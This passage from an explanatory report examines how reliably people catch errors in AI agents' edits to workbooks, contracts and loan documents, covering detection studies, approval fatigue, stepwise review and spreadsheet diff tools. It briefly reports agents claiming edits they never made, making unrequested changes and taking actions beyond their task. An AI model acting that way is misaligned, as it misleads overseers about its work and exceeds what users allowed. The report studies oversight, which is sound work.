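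Three people did the same tasks and averaged 82.8%, slightly below Opus 5. The gap was wider on tasks that combined several edits, where Opus 5 scored 84.4% and the people 69.4%. A person working in Word therefore does not always make fewer mistakes than an agent. However, the tasks used small documents made for the test and mostly concerned formatting and layout, not contractual obligations.

Some of the errors would still matter in a contract. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that types bullet characters instead of creating a list. The page looks almost the same, but Word doesn't treat the lines as a list. If an agent typed clause numbers the same way, they would look right until somebody inserted a new clause and the later numbers didn't update.

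Agents can also damage a .docx file by unzipping it and editing the XML directly. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes cases where this left mismatched names inside the file. Word may then refuse to open the document, or open it and discard the changes without warning. In the second case, the agent could report that it had added a liability cap when the contract has none.

### Unrequested changes to contracts

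None of the studies described here measures how often an agent changes a clause it had no reason to touch, which would be the most useful figure for contracts.

*RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject. It presents a system in which one AI agent lists the risks in a contract while others revise the text and check the revision. The researchers tested it on 711 contracts with small models of about 7 billion parameters, much weaker than the models in commercial products. With the best of these small models, the system resolved 84.2% of the listed risks, compared with 70.8% when the model worked alone. GPT-5 judged whether each risk was resolved.

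The main measures in Xu and colleagues are risks resolved, drafting quality and efficiency. None of them counts changes to clauses with no listed risk. A revision that fixed the liability clause but also dropped the "not" from "may not assign" would get full marks for resolving the liability risk, and the new sentence might well pass as good drafting.

The researchers don't give a rate, but in one of their examples the model working alone claimed to have added a missing notice requirement to a force majeure clause when it had left the text unchanged, so an agent's own summary is not evidence of what it did. The researchers also removed the penalty for long lists of issues. The system then flagged more minor and stylistic points and wrote longer revisions, but resolved almost no additional risks. This suggests that a narrow request reduces needless edits, although the researchers didn't count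 those edits separately.

Tests on other documents give low rates. Park and colleagues diagnosed 59 incorrect outputs from Opus 5 and classed four as off-target changes and one as an unrequested change. That is five cases in 642 tasks, or about 0.8%. Their preservation checks covered only selected properties for each task, so they may have missed other unwanted changes. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, found edits to unrelated files or topics in 0.2% of 1,267 submissions.

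A capable agent with a clear, narrow task probably makes few changes outside it. But contracts are longer, and a one-word change can do more harm. If the 0.8% rate applied to contracts, a team that made 100 requests would have slightly more than a 50% chance of at least one change outside the task. This is not a forecast, because the rate comes from five formatting errors by one model.

### An untraced figure of 27%

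Sabouri and colleagues write that up to 27% of agent failures are silent violations of state integrity, in which the result looks correct but the agent has damaged the underlying data. They attribute the figure to a survey of data-analysis agents, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues' *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025). Surveys mostly collect other people's results, so the measurement probably comes from an earlier study.

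One possible origin is *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents built on GPT-3.5. It recorded an "intact violation" whenever an answer was almost right but the agent had needlessly changed the original data, for example by overwriting a column while working out an intermediate result. Zhang and colleagues say that this happened sometimes but not frequently. On one of their four benchmarks, ignoring these violations raises the pass rate of an agent called CoML from 78.2% to 79.7%, so they account for about 7% of its failures. Another agent, Code Interpreter API, often committed them on the same benchmark. A maximum of 27% could conceivably come from an agent that did badly on one benchmark in this way, but the link is unconfirmed.

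Until somebody finds the original measurement, reviewers shouldn't use the 27% as an estimate for current agents. The figure is also a share of failures, not of edits. If an agent failed 10% of its tasks and 27% of those failures were silent, it would silently damage documents in 2.7% of its tasks.

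## What human reviewers notice

The harm from an agent's silent errors depends on how many of them a reviewer catches. In experiments, a person checking a spreadsheet alone typically finds 50% to 60% of the errors, and groups of three find about 80%. The participants knew they were looking for errors, so a busy manager looking over an agent's finished workbook probably catches a smaller share. None of these experiments used contracts, so the evidence for contracts is more indirect.

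### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually test reviewers by planting errors in a spreadsheet and measuring how many they find. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The researchers considered these errors simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants did better on accounting errors. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more of the formula errors.

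*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether reviewers find more errors when they can see the formulas. In the study, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet, some on paper and others on screen, with or without the formulas. Overall, they found about half of the errors. Those working on paper found more but took longer, while access to the formulas made no discernible difference. Even the group that had each formula printed directly under its result found no more errors, although it seemed to raise fewer false alarms.

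In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. In a later review, Panko reports an average of 60% across nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total.

Experience may matter more than the 1993 result suggests. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct a three-sheet workbook with 42 seeded errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and took less time than the students, who corrected 58%. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier study missed this difference because it relied on self-reported expertise. But their own study included only 13 professionals, who still left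 more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected.

Bishop and McDaid also recorded every cell that people selected. The share of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected, even though a cell counted as inspected after only 0.3 seconds. This correlation suggests that reviewers miss many errors because they never look at the cell, although careful people may both look at more cells and think harder about each one.

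Researchers may plant errors that are easier to find than natural ones, which would make these detection rates too high. Aurigemma and Panko tested this in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* by having students inspect spreadsheets containing real mistakes by other students. The detection rates were comparable to those for planted errors, so planting errors doesn't seem to have distorted the results much.

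All of these people were inspecting a spreadsheet closely, but many reviews consist only of checking whether the results seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers this a fair way to begin but finds no evidence that it removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones. A reviewer who did only this would almost certainly miss the wrong rate in the example workbook, because that error changes the forecast by only 0.2%.

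### Which errors people miss

An average of 60% hides large differences between types of error. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce detailed results from a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with nearly seven years' average spreadsheet experience looked for 15 seeded errors. They found 37% on average, and nobody found them all. (Auditing software averaged 27% but was better at some errors that people rarely noticed.) These are some of the results:

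| Seeded error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| "25" typed where the formula needs cell C25 | 55% |
| Formula uses an incomplete range | 52% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% |

On these figures, a reviewer has about an even chance of catching the missed row and a slightly worse chance of catching the wrong rate. The frozen forecast is harder to compare. Like the typed "25", it replaces a reference with a fixed number, but the "25" makes the result wrong, while the forecast still shows the right figure, so a reviewer has less reason to look at the cell.

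Panko gives rough detection rates of 85–99% for slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, 40–60% for faulty formulas and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as omissions. Anderson's participants did much worse on slips. Panko's higher rates may apply only to simple cases, since Panko says elsewhere that detection approached 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. The two sources also seem to disagree about omissions, probably because they mean different things by the term. A reviewer can inspect a formula that leaves out a variable, but has nothing to inspect when an item was never added.

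References to other sheets are especially easy to get wrong, both when building a workbook and when reviewing it. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook referred to the wrong cell on another sheet and needlessly multiplied its value by four. Only 38% of the professionals and 12% of the students corrected it. Another 46% of the professionals noticed a problem but corrected it wrongly, mostly by fixing the reference and leaving the multiplication. A reviewer who finds one fault in a formula should therefore read the rest of it. The forecast in the example workbook also takes its rate from another sheet, so Anderson's 42% may overestimate how often reviewers would catch the wrong rate.

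Looking at a cell again did not help much either. Another formula had a limit of 7,000 instead of the 70,000 given in the sheet's instructions. Nearly all the professionals visited that cell exactly twice, but only 38% corrected it, none of them on the second visit. Those who corrected it spent an average of 12 to 14 seconds there on each visit. Among the students, 58% corrected it. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't read it closely.

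People also find more of what they expect to matter. The professionals corrected only 17% of spelling and other clerical errors, which most of them considered irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin on a very similar workbook, students knew there might be spelling errors and found 66%. This suggests that a reviewer asked to tidy up a contract's drafting may pay little attention to whether an obligation has changed.

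The nearest evidence on contracts comes from proofreading. Panko reports that people catch about 85–95% of spelling mistakes that produce a non-word, but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. In the softened duty, "shall" becomes "may", a real word that keeps the sentence grammatical. Deleting "not" from "may not assign" leaves no wrong word to notice. People who read the new version without the old one beside it probably catch fewer than 70% of such changes, though none of these studies measured this.

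### What a second reader adds

If one reader finds 56% of the errors, which is Panko's figure for the 1993 experiment, that reader misses 44%. Suppose a second reader is equally good, and that whether the second finds an error doesn't depend on whether the first did. Both then miss an error with probability 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%, so together they find 81%:

1 − (1 − 0.56)² = 0.81

Groups of reviewers find fewer errors than the formula for independent readers predicts. In Panko's 1999 experiment, students inspected a spreadsheet alone, then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again. Individuals found 63% of the errors, so three independent readers would find 95% (1 − 0.37³), but the groups found 83%. In the meetings, the students found no new errors and only pooled what they had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught earlier.

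Bishop and McDaid got nearly the same result without any meetings. They took the students' individual results, combined them in every possible group of three, and found that the average group would have corrected 81% of the errors. Three independent readers who each corrected 58% of the errors would have reached 93%. Since these students never worked together, poor discussion can't explain the difference.

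A second reader adds less than the average detection rate would suggest, because some errors are harder than others for everybody. Suppose any one reader has a 90% chance of finding each of the easy errors, which make up half the total, and a 22% chance of finding each of the hard ones. One reader then finds 56% of the errors on average. Two readers find 99% of the easy errors but only 39% of the hard ones, or 69% overall, compared with 81% if all the errors were equally hard to find. In Anderson's experiment, the same calculation for each of the 15 errors gives 55% for two readers instead of 60%.

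Reviewers in the same office are probably less independent than these students. They may share the same training and assumptions about how a forecast should work, and the second reviewer often sees the first one's comments. If both start from the agent's summary of its changes, both are likely to miss whatever the summary leaves out.

A second reader is still worth having. Panko found that groups helped most with the errors that individuals were least likely to catch. But the benefit comes from separate inspections, so two people who review a workbook together on a call may gain little.

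### Why reviewers think they have found everything

People overestimate how accurate their spreadsheets are. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003), students built a two-year income forecast and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made at least one. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought their own forecast was correct, well over half raised their hands. Groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups' estimates were closer to the truth mainly because the groups made fewer errors.

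These students were judging their own spreadsheets, but the 1999 experiment also found overconfidence in people who worked alone to inspect someone else's. This is partly because people know only about the errors they have caught. A reviewer who finds five errors in an agent's workbook may feel thorough, but at a detection rate of 56%, there were probably about nine, so about four remain.

Good presentation can make reviewers overconfident. Panko cites a 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people had the most confidence in a long, well-formatted spreadsheet, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. Agents can quickly produce long, neatly formatted workbooks, and the formatting is no evidence that the formulas are right.

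Panko then tested whether a warning would help. Before building two spreadsheets, 28 students learned that 80% of earlier participants had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. Another 27 students got no warning. The warned students put their own chance of error at 56%, compared with 37% for the others. In the warned group, 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others.

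This apparently large improvement amounts to about seven students against two. The paper gives a significance level of 0.40, probably a misprint for 0.04, the one-sided value for its test statistic of 1.78. A two-sided test gives about 0.075, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is still encouraging because the warning took almost no effort. However, three-quarters of the warned students got at least one spreadsheet wrong, and by the end of the task the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant.

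Detailed feedback probably helps reviewers more than a general warning. Panko describes research in which expert bridge players, who see and analyse the outcome of every hand, judged their chances accurately. Blackjack dealers, who see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, were no better than lay people. Reviewers of AI edits are in much the same position as the dealers if nobody tells them what they missed. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in agents' output to check whether users catch them.

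### Loan documents altered by an agent

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave people documents that an AI agent had altered. The study started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar PDFs. Coding agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 altered files. The amounts, dates, balances and layouts stayed the same.

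Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files. They knew the work was for research but not that anything had been altered. Of their 132 judgements, only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern caused by an actual edit. They marked 115 files as clear. The other three were suspicions about features that were also in the genuine documents, such as an account with a zero balance.

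All 14 successes came from mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement. The researchers knew the editing process had left these mismatches and kept them in.

| Mismatch in the file | Judgements | Supported concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Appearance didn't help reviewers identify altered statements. In seven of the successful judgements, the reviewer also said that the page looked cropped or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked the same. A reviewer who looks for visual signs of tampering may therefore wrongly credit them for a correct judgement.

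Three reviewers are too few to establish how well loan professionals detect altered documents. Even if 63% of the profession would catch a particular fault, three people picked at random would all miss it about 5% of the time (0.37³). Each reviewer also saw a different set of files, so nobody can separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the files. The 132 judgements aren't independent, because the same person made dozens of them and the same identifiers recur.

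The study has other weaknesses. The packages contained no unaltered files, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The task paid $25 or $30, and the advertisement said it would take one to three hours. Even three hours allows less than four minutes a file for a package of 47, and nobody recorded how long the reviewers spent. One reviewer later corrected the results, changing 18 judgements from suspicious to clear. Some of the researchers work for Scam.ai, which develops fraud-detection products and benefits if human review looks weak.

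The 10.6% should therefore not be used as a detection rate elsewhere. The more useful result is that people were better at comparing two items in one file than items in different files, which fits what the spreadsheet experiments found about references to other sheets. The narrowed definition of "Fees" would be even harder to catch, because the loan documents contained contradictions, while the contract remains entirely consistent after the edit. A reviewer could find the change only by comparing the new version with the baseline or with what the parties had agreed.

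### Reviewing each step or the finished file

If reviewers miss so much in finished documents, involving them earlier might help. Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an Excel add-in whose agent works in steps and waits for the user after each one. Before starting, it shows a plan and an editable list of assumptions, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills.

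The user can ask questions or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original for comparison. In the example workbook, it could pause after writing the forecast and show that the formula takes its growth rate from Inputs!B2. A user who knew that B2 held last year's rate could correct it before the agent used the result in later steps.

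Sixteen people aged 21 to 31, mostly graduate students, tried PISTA and a baseline agent on two financial tasks, using one tool for each task. The baseline was PISTA without its special features, so it made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| Measure | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Coded points in participants' explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |
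| Average words per correction or new prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The clearest improvements were in understanding and convenience. With PISTA, participants gave significantly fuller accounts of what the agent had done, including its steps and formulas. Their prompts were significantly shorter, because they could ask to change one step without describing the whole task again. They also rated PISTA as more helpful and felt more in control.

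The results for finding and fixing errors are much weaker. The averages of 2.12 and 1.75 issues per session amount to 34 and 28 issues over 16 sessions, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report this difference as statistically significant. They also don't say how many issues there were to find, so the detection rate is unknown.

The difference in task success is smaller still. Each task had five requirements, so 0.53 against 0.50 is a difference of two or three requirements out of 80. Results varied so much between participants that the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 20 percentage points worse to nearly 30 better. (This rough range treats the two sets of sessions as separate groups, because the paper doesn't give the figures needed to allow for the same people using both tools.)

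Sabouri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that meaningful oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made" rather than better review afterwards. Their experiment can't show this, because neither group had a better way to review the finished file. The baseline offered only a summary, with no list of changed formulas and no comparison with the earlier version. A fair test would give one group PISTA and the other a good comparison tool, and plant the same errors in both groups' files.

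Several participants said that PISTA led them to problems they would otherwise have missed. One said the output would have been zero if they hadn't gone back and looked. These reports deserve serious attention, but people are poor judges of what they would have missed. Some of the benefit may also come from features that don't require working in steps. For example, a tool could show each formula and the cells it uses after the agent has finished, although the 1996 experiment gives some reason to doubt that seeing formulas is enough.

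Greater trust in PISTA may be a drawback. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Participants met only about half of the requirements with either tool, so checking less thoroughly was not obviously justified.

Stepwise review also can't catch every error, because a later step can make an earlier one wrong. In the missed-row example, a user might approve the total and then, three steps later, approve the insertion of the late item. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so the error can only be found by checking the finished workbook. A final check is weaker on choices whose reasons are no longer visible, such as which growth rate to use, and an explanation when the choice is made can help. The two kinds of review catch partly different errors, and the PISTA study gives no good reason to drop either.

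### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

Involving people at every step works only if they keep paying attention. Participants in the first PISTA study found that very small steps disrupted their work, so the final version groups minor operations together. In the contract with the softened duty, a reviewer who had to approve each of the forty minor edits separately might also approve the change from "shall" to "may" without noticing its importance.

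Researchers call it approval fatigue when people get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve actions without examining them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. Most of the evidence comes from software work and general computer use, where agents ask permission to run commands or open files.

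*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. People chose to make these reports, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is among all users.

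The uninformative prompts matter particularly for workbooks, because a request to run a Python script looks routine and the user has no practical way to see whether the script will also replace formulas with fixed numbers.

People also approve actions that they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. In that group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the task required, and users had personally approved 133 of them when the system stopped to ask. The 148 actions exclude those that users refused, so these figures don't show how often users approved such requests. Only 26 of the 140 rules that users wrote settled a question in advance, and the rest left the decision for later.

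A long record of approvals is weak evidence that someone checked the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. Similarly, a log showing that a lawyer accepted forty-one tracked changes in two minutes is weak evidence that the lawyer checked them.

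Reviewers can also over-rely on AI when they aren't tired, because fluent text seems to need less work. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters when AI had written the draft. When they didn't know who had written it, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI drafts. The difference came mainly from qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than their opinions about AI. People with doctorates, however, edited the AI drafts more.

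Fewer edits may mean that the AI drafts needed fewer. The experiment didn't plant errors, so it can't show that people missed any. But a contract clause that has lost its "not" reads just as fluently as before, so a reviewer who looks for problems where the writing is awkward will pass over it. Expectations can also affect how thoroughly an AI reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one checked far fewer figures when told that errors were rarer than they were.

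In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Sabouri and colleagues, interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on AI, but people preferred the less demanding interfaces, with which they did worse. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a review tool. Vasconcelos and colleagues later found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when explanations made the answers easier to check. A reviewer needs only a few seconds to judge a prompt stating that Summary!B1 will change from a formula to the fixed number 126,000, but could need several minutes to judge a page of code that makes the same change.

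## Comparing two versions of a workbook

Reviewers often miss an error because they never look at the cell it is in. A diff, a computed list of the differences between two versions of a file, largely solves that problem because it lists changed formulas no matter which sheet they are on. It can't find an error that was already in the earlier version, so the calculation itself still has to be tested. A diff also requires the earlier version, which may not have been kept. For *Comparing Spreadsheets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Meerkerk (2019) interviewed six Excel users about how they kept versions. One worked with financial models in which each week's new file overwrote the old one.

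### From two files to a list of changes

An .xlsx file unzips into XML text, but harmless edits can rearrange much of that text. This is because Excel may store a repeated word in one place and point to it from each cell, and it numbers the files that hold the sheets. A spreadsheet diff therefore loads both workbooks and compares their contents in stages instead of comparing the XML directly.

The first stage pairs the sheets. CompareXL, Meerkerk's prototype, pairs sheets that have the same name, then tries to pair the rest by an internal identifier that Excel keeps when a user renames a sheet. Other software may drop this identifier, and a renamed sheet would then look like one deletion and one insertion.

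The second stage aligns the rows and columns, and it has to come before any comparison of cells. Suppose column A of the Sales sheet holds the month names, and an agent inserts a row for a refund between January and February. A tool that skips alignment compares row 3 of the old version with row 3 of the new one, so it compares February with the refund. It then compares March with February, April with March and so on, until it compares the total with December. It reports all 13 rows from row 3 to row 15 as changed, although the agent inserted only one. On a sheet with 10,000 rows, the same insertion would produce thousands of false reports, and the reviewer would have to find the real change among them.

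Most tools align rows by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of rows that appear in both versions in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. Text comparison has worked this way since the 1970s, when Hunt and McIlroy, in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, described the Unix program diff. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i rows of the baseline and the first j rows of the new version. It is zero if i or j is zero. Otherwise:

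- if baseline row i matches new row j, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1
- if they don't match, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

The program fills in a table of these lengths and then works backwards through it to find which rows it matched. Unmatched baseline rows count as deleted and unmatched new rows as inserted. In the refund example, the twelve month rows match and the refund row is unmatched. The total row is also unmatched in both versions because Excel has widened the range in its formula, so the program has to pair the two total rows by similarity and compare their cells.

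If a workbook has identical rows, comparing two versions may not show which row was added. The example workbook has sales of 10,000 in every month, so without the month names, nobody could tell from the two files which 10,000 an agent had added.

CompareXL reduces each cell to a 32-bit number and combines these into one number per row, so it can match whole rows without reading every cell again. If only 10 rows in 10,000 have changed, it then only has to inspect a thousandth of the cells.

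In the third stage, the tool compares each pair of cells. Each cell is empty, holds a typed value, or holds a formula with its stored value. CompareXL has a separate category for a formula that has become a value, as happens in the frozen forecast. When both cells hold formulas, it compares only the formulas, because one new sales figure can change thousands of stored values.

I think a reviewer needs separate lists of changed formulas and changed stored values, to see both what the agent did and the effects. If a result changed but none of the formulas or inputs behind it did, the cause may be a redirected named range, a macro, a link to another file or an outdated stored value. Workbooks saved with openpyxl have no stored values for their formulas, so it's best to recalculate copies of both versions in Excel before comparing results.

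The last stage groups the changes. If someone imports 100,000 rows of ten columns onto a new sheet, one entry for the import is more useful than a million entries for single cells. CompareXL joins adjacent changed cells into a block and labels the block as a change to data (typed values), model (formulas) or structure (rows, columns and sheets). A block can contain more than one kind of change, so a formula an agent overwrote with a number could be inside a block of legitimately updated formulas. A reviewer would have to expand the block to find it.

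### How reliably tools align rows and columns

Aligning rows and columns together is much harder than aligning lines of text. *GriTS* (Smock, Pesala and Abraham, 2022), a paper on recognising tables in documents, notes that finding the largest part two grids have in common is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical time. Spreadsheet tools therefore use approximations.

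SheetDiff, by Chambers, Erwig and Luckey (2010), improves the match between two sheets one step at a time. It finds the row and the column with the most differences, tries inserting or deleting each, keeps whichever change brings the sheets closest together, and repeats. Choosing the best change at each step can still produce a poor final match, and SheetDiff sometimes never finishes because it keeps inserting and deleting the same row.

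RowColAlign, a later algorithm by Harutyunyan and colleagues, aligns rows and columns separately with a two-level version of the method above. It scores how well each row of one sheet matches each row of the other, finds the best sequence of matching rows, and does the same for columns.

RowColAlign's designers compared it with SheetDiff on artificially generated sheets. They deleted rows and columns at random, altered single cells, and checked whether each algorithm recovered exactly those changes. According to Meerkerk, SheetDiff made errors even on moderately difficult sheets. On the hardest ones, its error rates were 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on how many different values the cells could hold. RowColAlign made no errors.

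That result is impressive, but the test sheets contained no formulas, which cause most of the difficulty in a real workbook. RowColAlign is also slow. For a sheet with n rows and n columns, its running time grows with n⁴, so doubling both dimensions can make it take 16 times as long. CompareXL runs it only on the parts of a sheet that simpler matching leaves unresolved. Meerkerk also counted two blank cells as only half a match, because mostly blank rows kept getting paired wrongly.

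Meerkerk then tested CompareXL on 31 documented corrections of real errors in spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, for which both the faulty and the corrected files exist. CompareXL identified 29, including all 12 range errors and all three wrong references. It missed a change in a reference to another file and reported one formula change as a change of value. This shows that the tool lists nearly all such changes, but not that a reader would notice them in a long list. Each correction also involved an edit to the faulty item, unlike the missed row, where the problem is that nobody edited the total.

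CompareXL produced a result for 95% of 1,973 pairs of real spreadsheets, but it had not finished comparing three of 16 very large pairs after an hour. Five of the six people who tried it rated its detection of row and column changes as only "sometimes correct", because it made mistakes when both had changed at once. If an agent has to restructure both the rows and columns of a sheet, a reviewer will probably get a cleaner diff by having it save one version after the row changes and another after the column changes.

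### Relative notation and DiffXL

Inserting a row also changes the text of formulas below it. For example, =B5*C5, which multiplies price by quantity in row 5, becomes =B6*C6 when the row moves down by one. In relative notation (R1C1), both versions are =RC[-2]*RC[-1], which multiplies the value two columns to the left by the value one column to the left in the same row. A diff in relative notation therefore shows no change, however many rows have moved.

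Relative notation also shows which formulas are copies of each other. DiffXL, described in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (John Hunt, 2009), uses this to summarise each sheet as a list of rectangles. The cells in a rectangle either all have the same relative formula or all have no formula. The list gives each rectangle's position and size, whether it holds formulas or values, and the formula if there is one.

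In Hunt's example, every cell in a rectangle of five rows by two columns should contain =Data!RC, which fetches the cell in the same position on a sheet called Data. But somebody has typed 96.105 over one of the formulas, which splits the rectangle into four: the whole first column, the two cells above the number, the number itself and the two cells below it. Four lines in the list replace one, which is hard to miss when the two versions' lists are side by side.

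For typed values, DiffXL can store a checksum, a short code computed from all the values in a rectangle. If the checksum changes, at least one value has changed, but a reviewer has to open both files to see which. Using a checksum lets an auditor check the lists without seeing confidential figures.

Hunt also suggests a risk rating for each kind of change, which users can adjust. Moving or sorting a whole range is low risk, changing headings is medium, and adding or deleting a sheet or overwriting a formula is high. I would raise two of these ratings for an agent's edits. The first is sorting, because if one column moves without the others, the figures end up beside the wrong items, as in TransAlta's bids. The second is a formula change across an entire range, which Hunt places in the middle of the list, below a single overwritten cell. If agents repeat their mistakes consistently, as Thorne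 and Collins expect, the change across the range could be more serious.

Hunt acknowledges that combining the ratings takes judgement, since it isn't obvious whether three low-risk changes add up to a low, medium or high overall risk. DiffXL's lists leave out macros, named ranges and data connections, which need separate checks.

### The three workbook edits

The next table shows what three kinds of diff would report for each edit to the example workbook, assuming each one aligns the rows first. The value diff compares typed and stored values, the ordinary formula diff compares formulas as Excel normally displays them, and the last compares formulas in relative notation. The third line shows a correct version of the missed row for comparison.

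| Edit | Value diff | Ordinary formula diff | Relative-notation diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast | Nothing | Forecast: formula becomes 126,000 | Forecast: formula becomes 126,000 |
| Missed row | New item of 8,000 | Forecast: Sales!B14 becomes Sales!B15 | Total: rows −12 to −1 become −13 to −2. Forecast: Sales!R[13]C becomes Sales!R[14]C |
| Late item added correctly | New item of 8,000. Total: 120,000 becomes 128,000. Forecast: 126,000 becomes 134,400 | Total: B2:B13 becomes B2:B14. Forecast: Sales!B14 becomes Sales!B15 | Total: rows −12 to −1 become −13 to −1. Forecast: Sales!R[13]C becomes Sales!R[14]C |
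| Wrong rate | Forecast: 126,000 becomes 125,760 | Forecast: Inputs!B1 becomes Inputs!B2 | Forecast: Inputs!RC becomes Inputs!R[1]C |

Either formula diff catches the frozen forecast, while a value diff is useless for it.

An ordinary formula diff is misleading in the case of the missed row. It reports a change in the forecast, where Excel has correctly updated the reference to the total's new cell. It doesn't report the total, because its text is still =SUM(B2:B13). In relative notation, the total changes from =SUM(R[-12]C:R[-1]C) to =SUM(R[-13]C:R[-2]C). The range used to end one row above the total and now ends two rows above it, so it leaves out the late item.

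However, the correct version changes the total's relative formula too, to =SUM(R[-13]C:R[-1]C). A reviewer who sees only that the total has changed can't tell the two cases apart, and needs to check that the range still ends at the row directly above the total.

CompareXL handles inserted rows differently. It adjusts the old formula for the insertion before comparing it with the new one, and reports a change only if the two still differ. This removes the harmless report about the forecast. But inserting a row below B13 doesn't affect =SUM(B2:B13), so CompareXL reports no formula change when the total misses the new row, and reports one when the total correctly includes it. The rule is reasonable because it aims to list what somebody actually edited, but it makes the faulty workbook look cleaner than the correct one. The value diff is a useful clue because it shows a new sale of 8,000 but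 no change in the total or the forecast.

All three diffs report the wrong rate, although a value diff that ignores changes below 1% would hide it. The error is harder to catch if the agent makes it by copying the formula down a row. If the reference to the total has dollar signs, the original and the copy are both =Sales!R14C2*(1+Inputs!RC) in relative notation, so the copy looks consistent with the cell above it even though it uses last year's rate. Some tools shorten their reports by listing only distinct relative formulas, and the copy adds none. DiffXL would at least show that the rectangle had grown from one row to two.

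### What current tools read and ignore

Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare is the obvious choice for people who have it. It comes only with enterprise and equivalent editions of Excel for Windows, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*, and users start it from the Inquire tab. Guiding Tech's *How to use Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare to analyze Excel file versions* explains its separate options for entered values, calculated values, formulas, names and macros, so a user can compare values and formulas separately. Wichita State University's *Excel* guide notes that users can export the list of differences to a new workbook but can't accept or reject changes as they can in Word.

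Meerkerk tested Spreadsheet Compare and nine other tools on a small workbook with known changes and on a large one with 202 sheets. Spreadsheet Compare took over ten minutes on the large one and then stopped responding, and several others crashed or never finished. None of the ten recognised that a block of cells had moved, so they showed the move as deletions and insertions. These results date from 2019, and newer versions may do better.

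The table compares Spreadsheet Compare with xltrail and CompareXL. Xltrail is a version-control service that works with Git, the system most programmers use to store successive versions of their files.

| Type of change | Spreadsheet Compare | xltrail | CompareXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows or columns inserted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheet hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Row or column hidden | No | No | Yes |
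| Named ranges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Macros | Yes | Yes | No |
| Validation rules | No separate option | Not tested | No |
| Conditional formats | No separate option | Not tested | No |
| Pivot caches | No separate option | Not tested | No |

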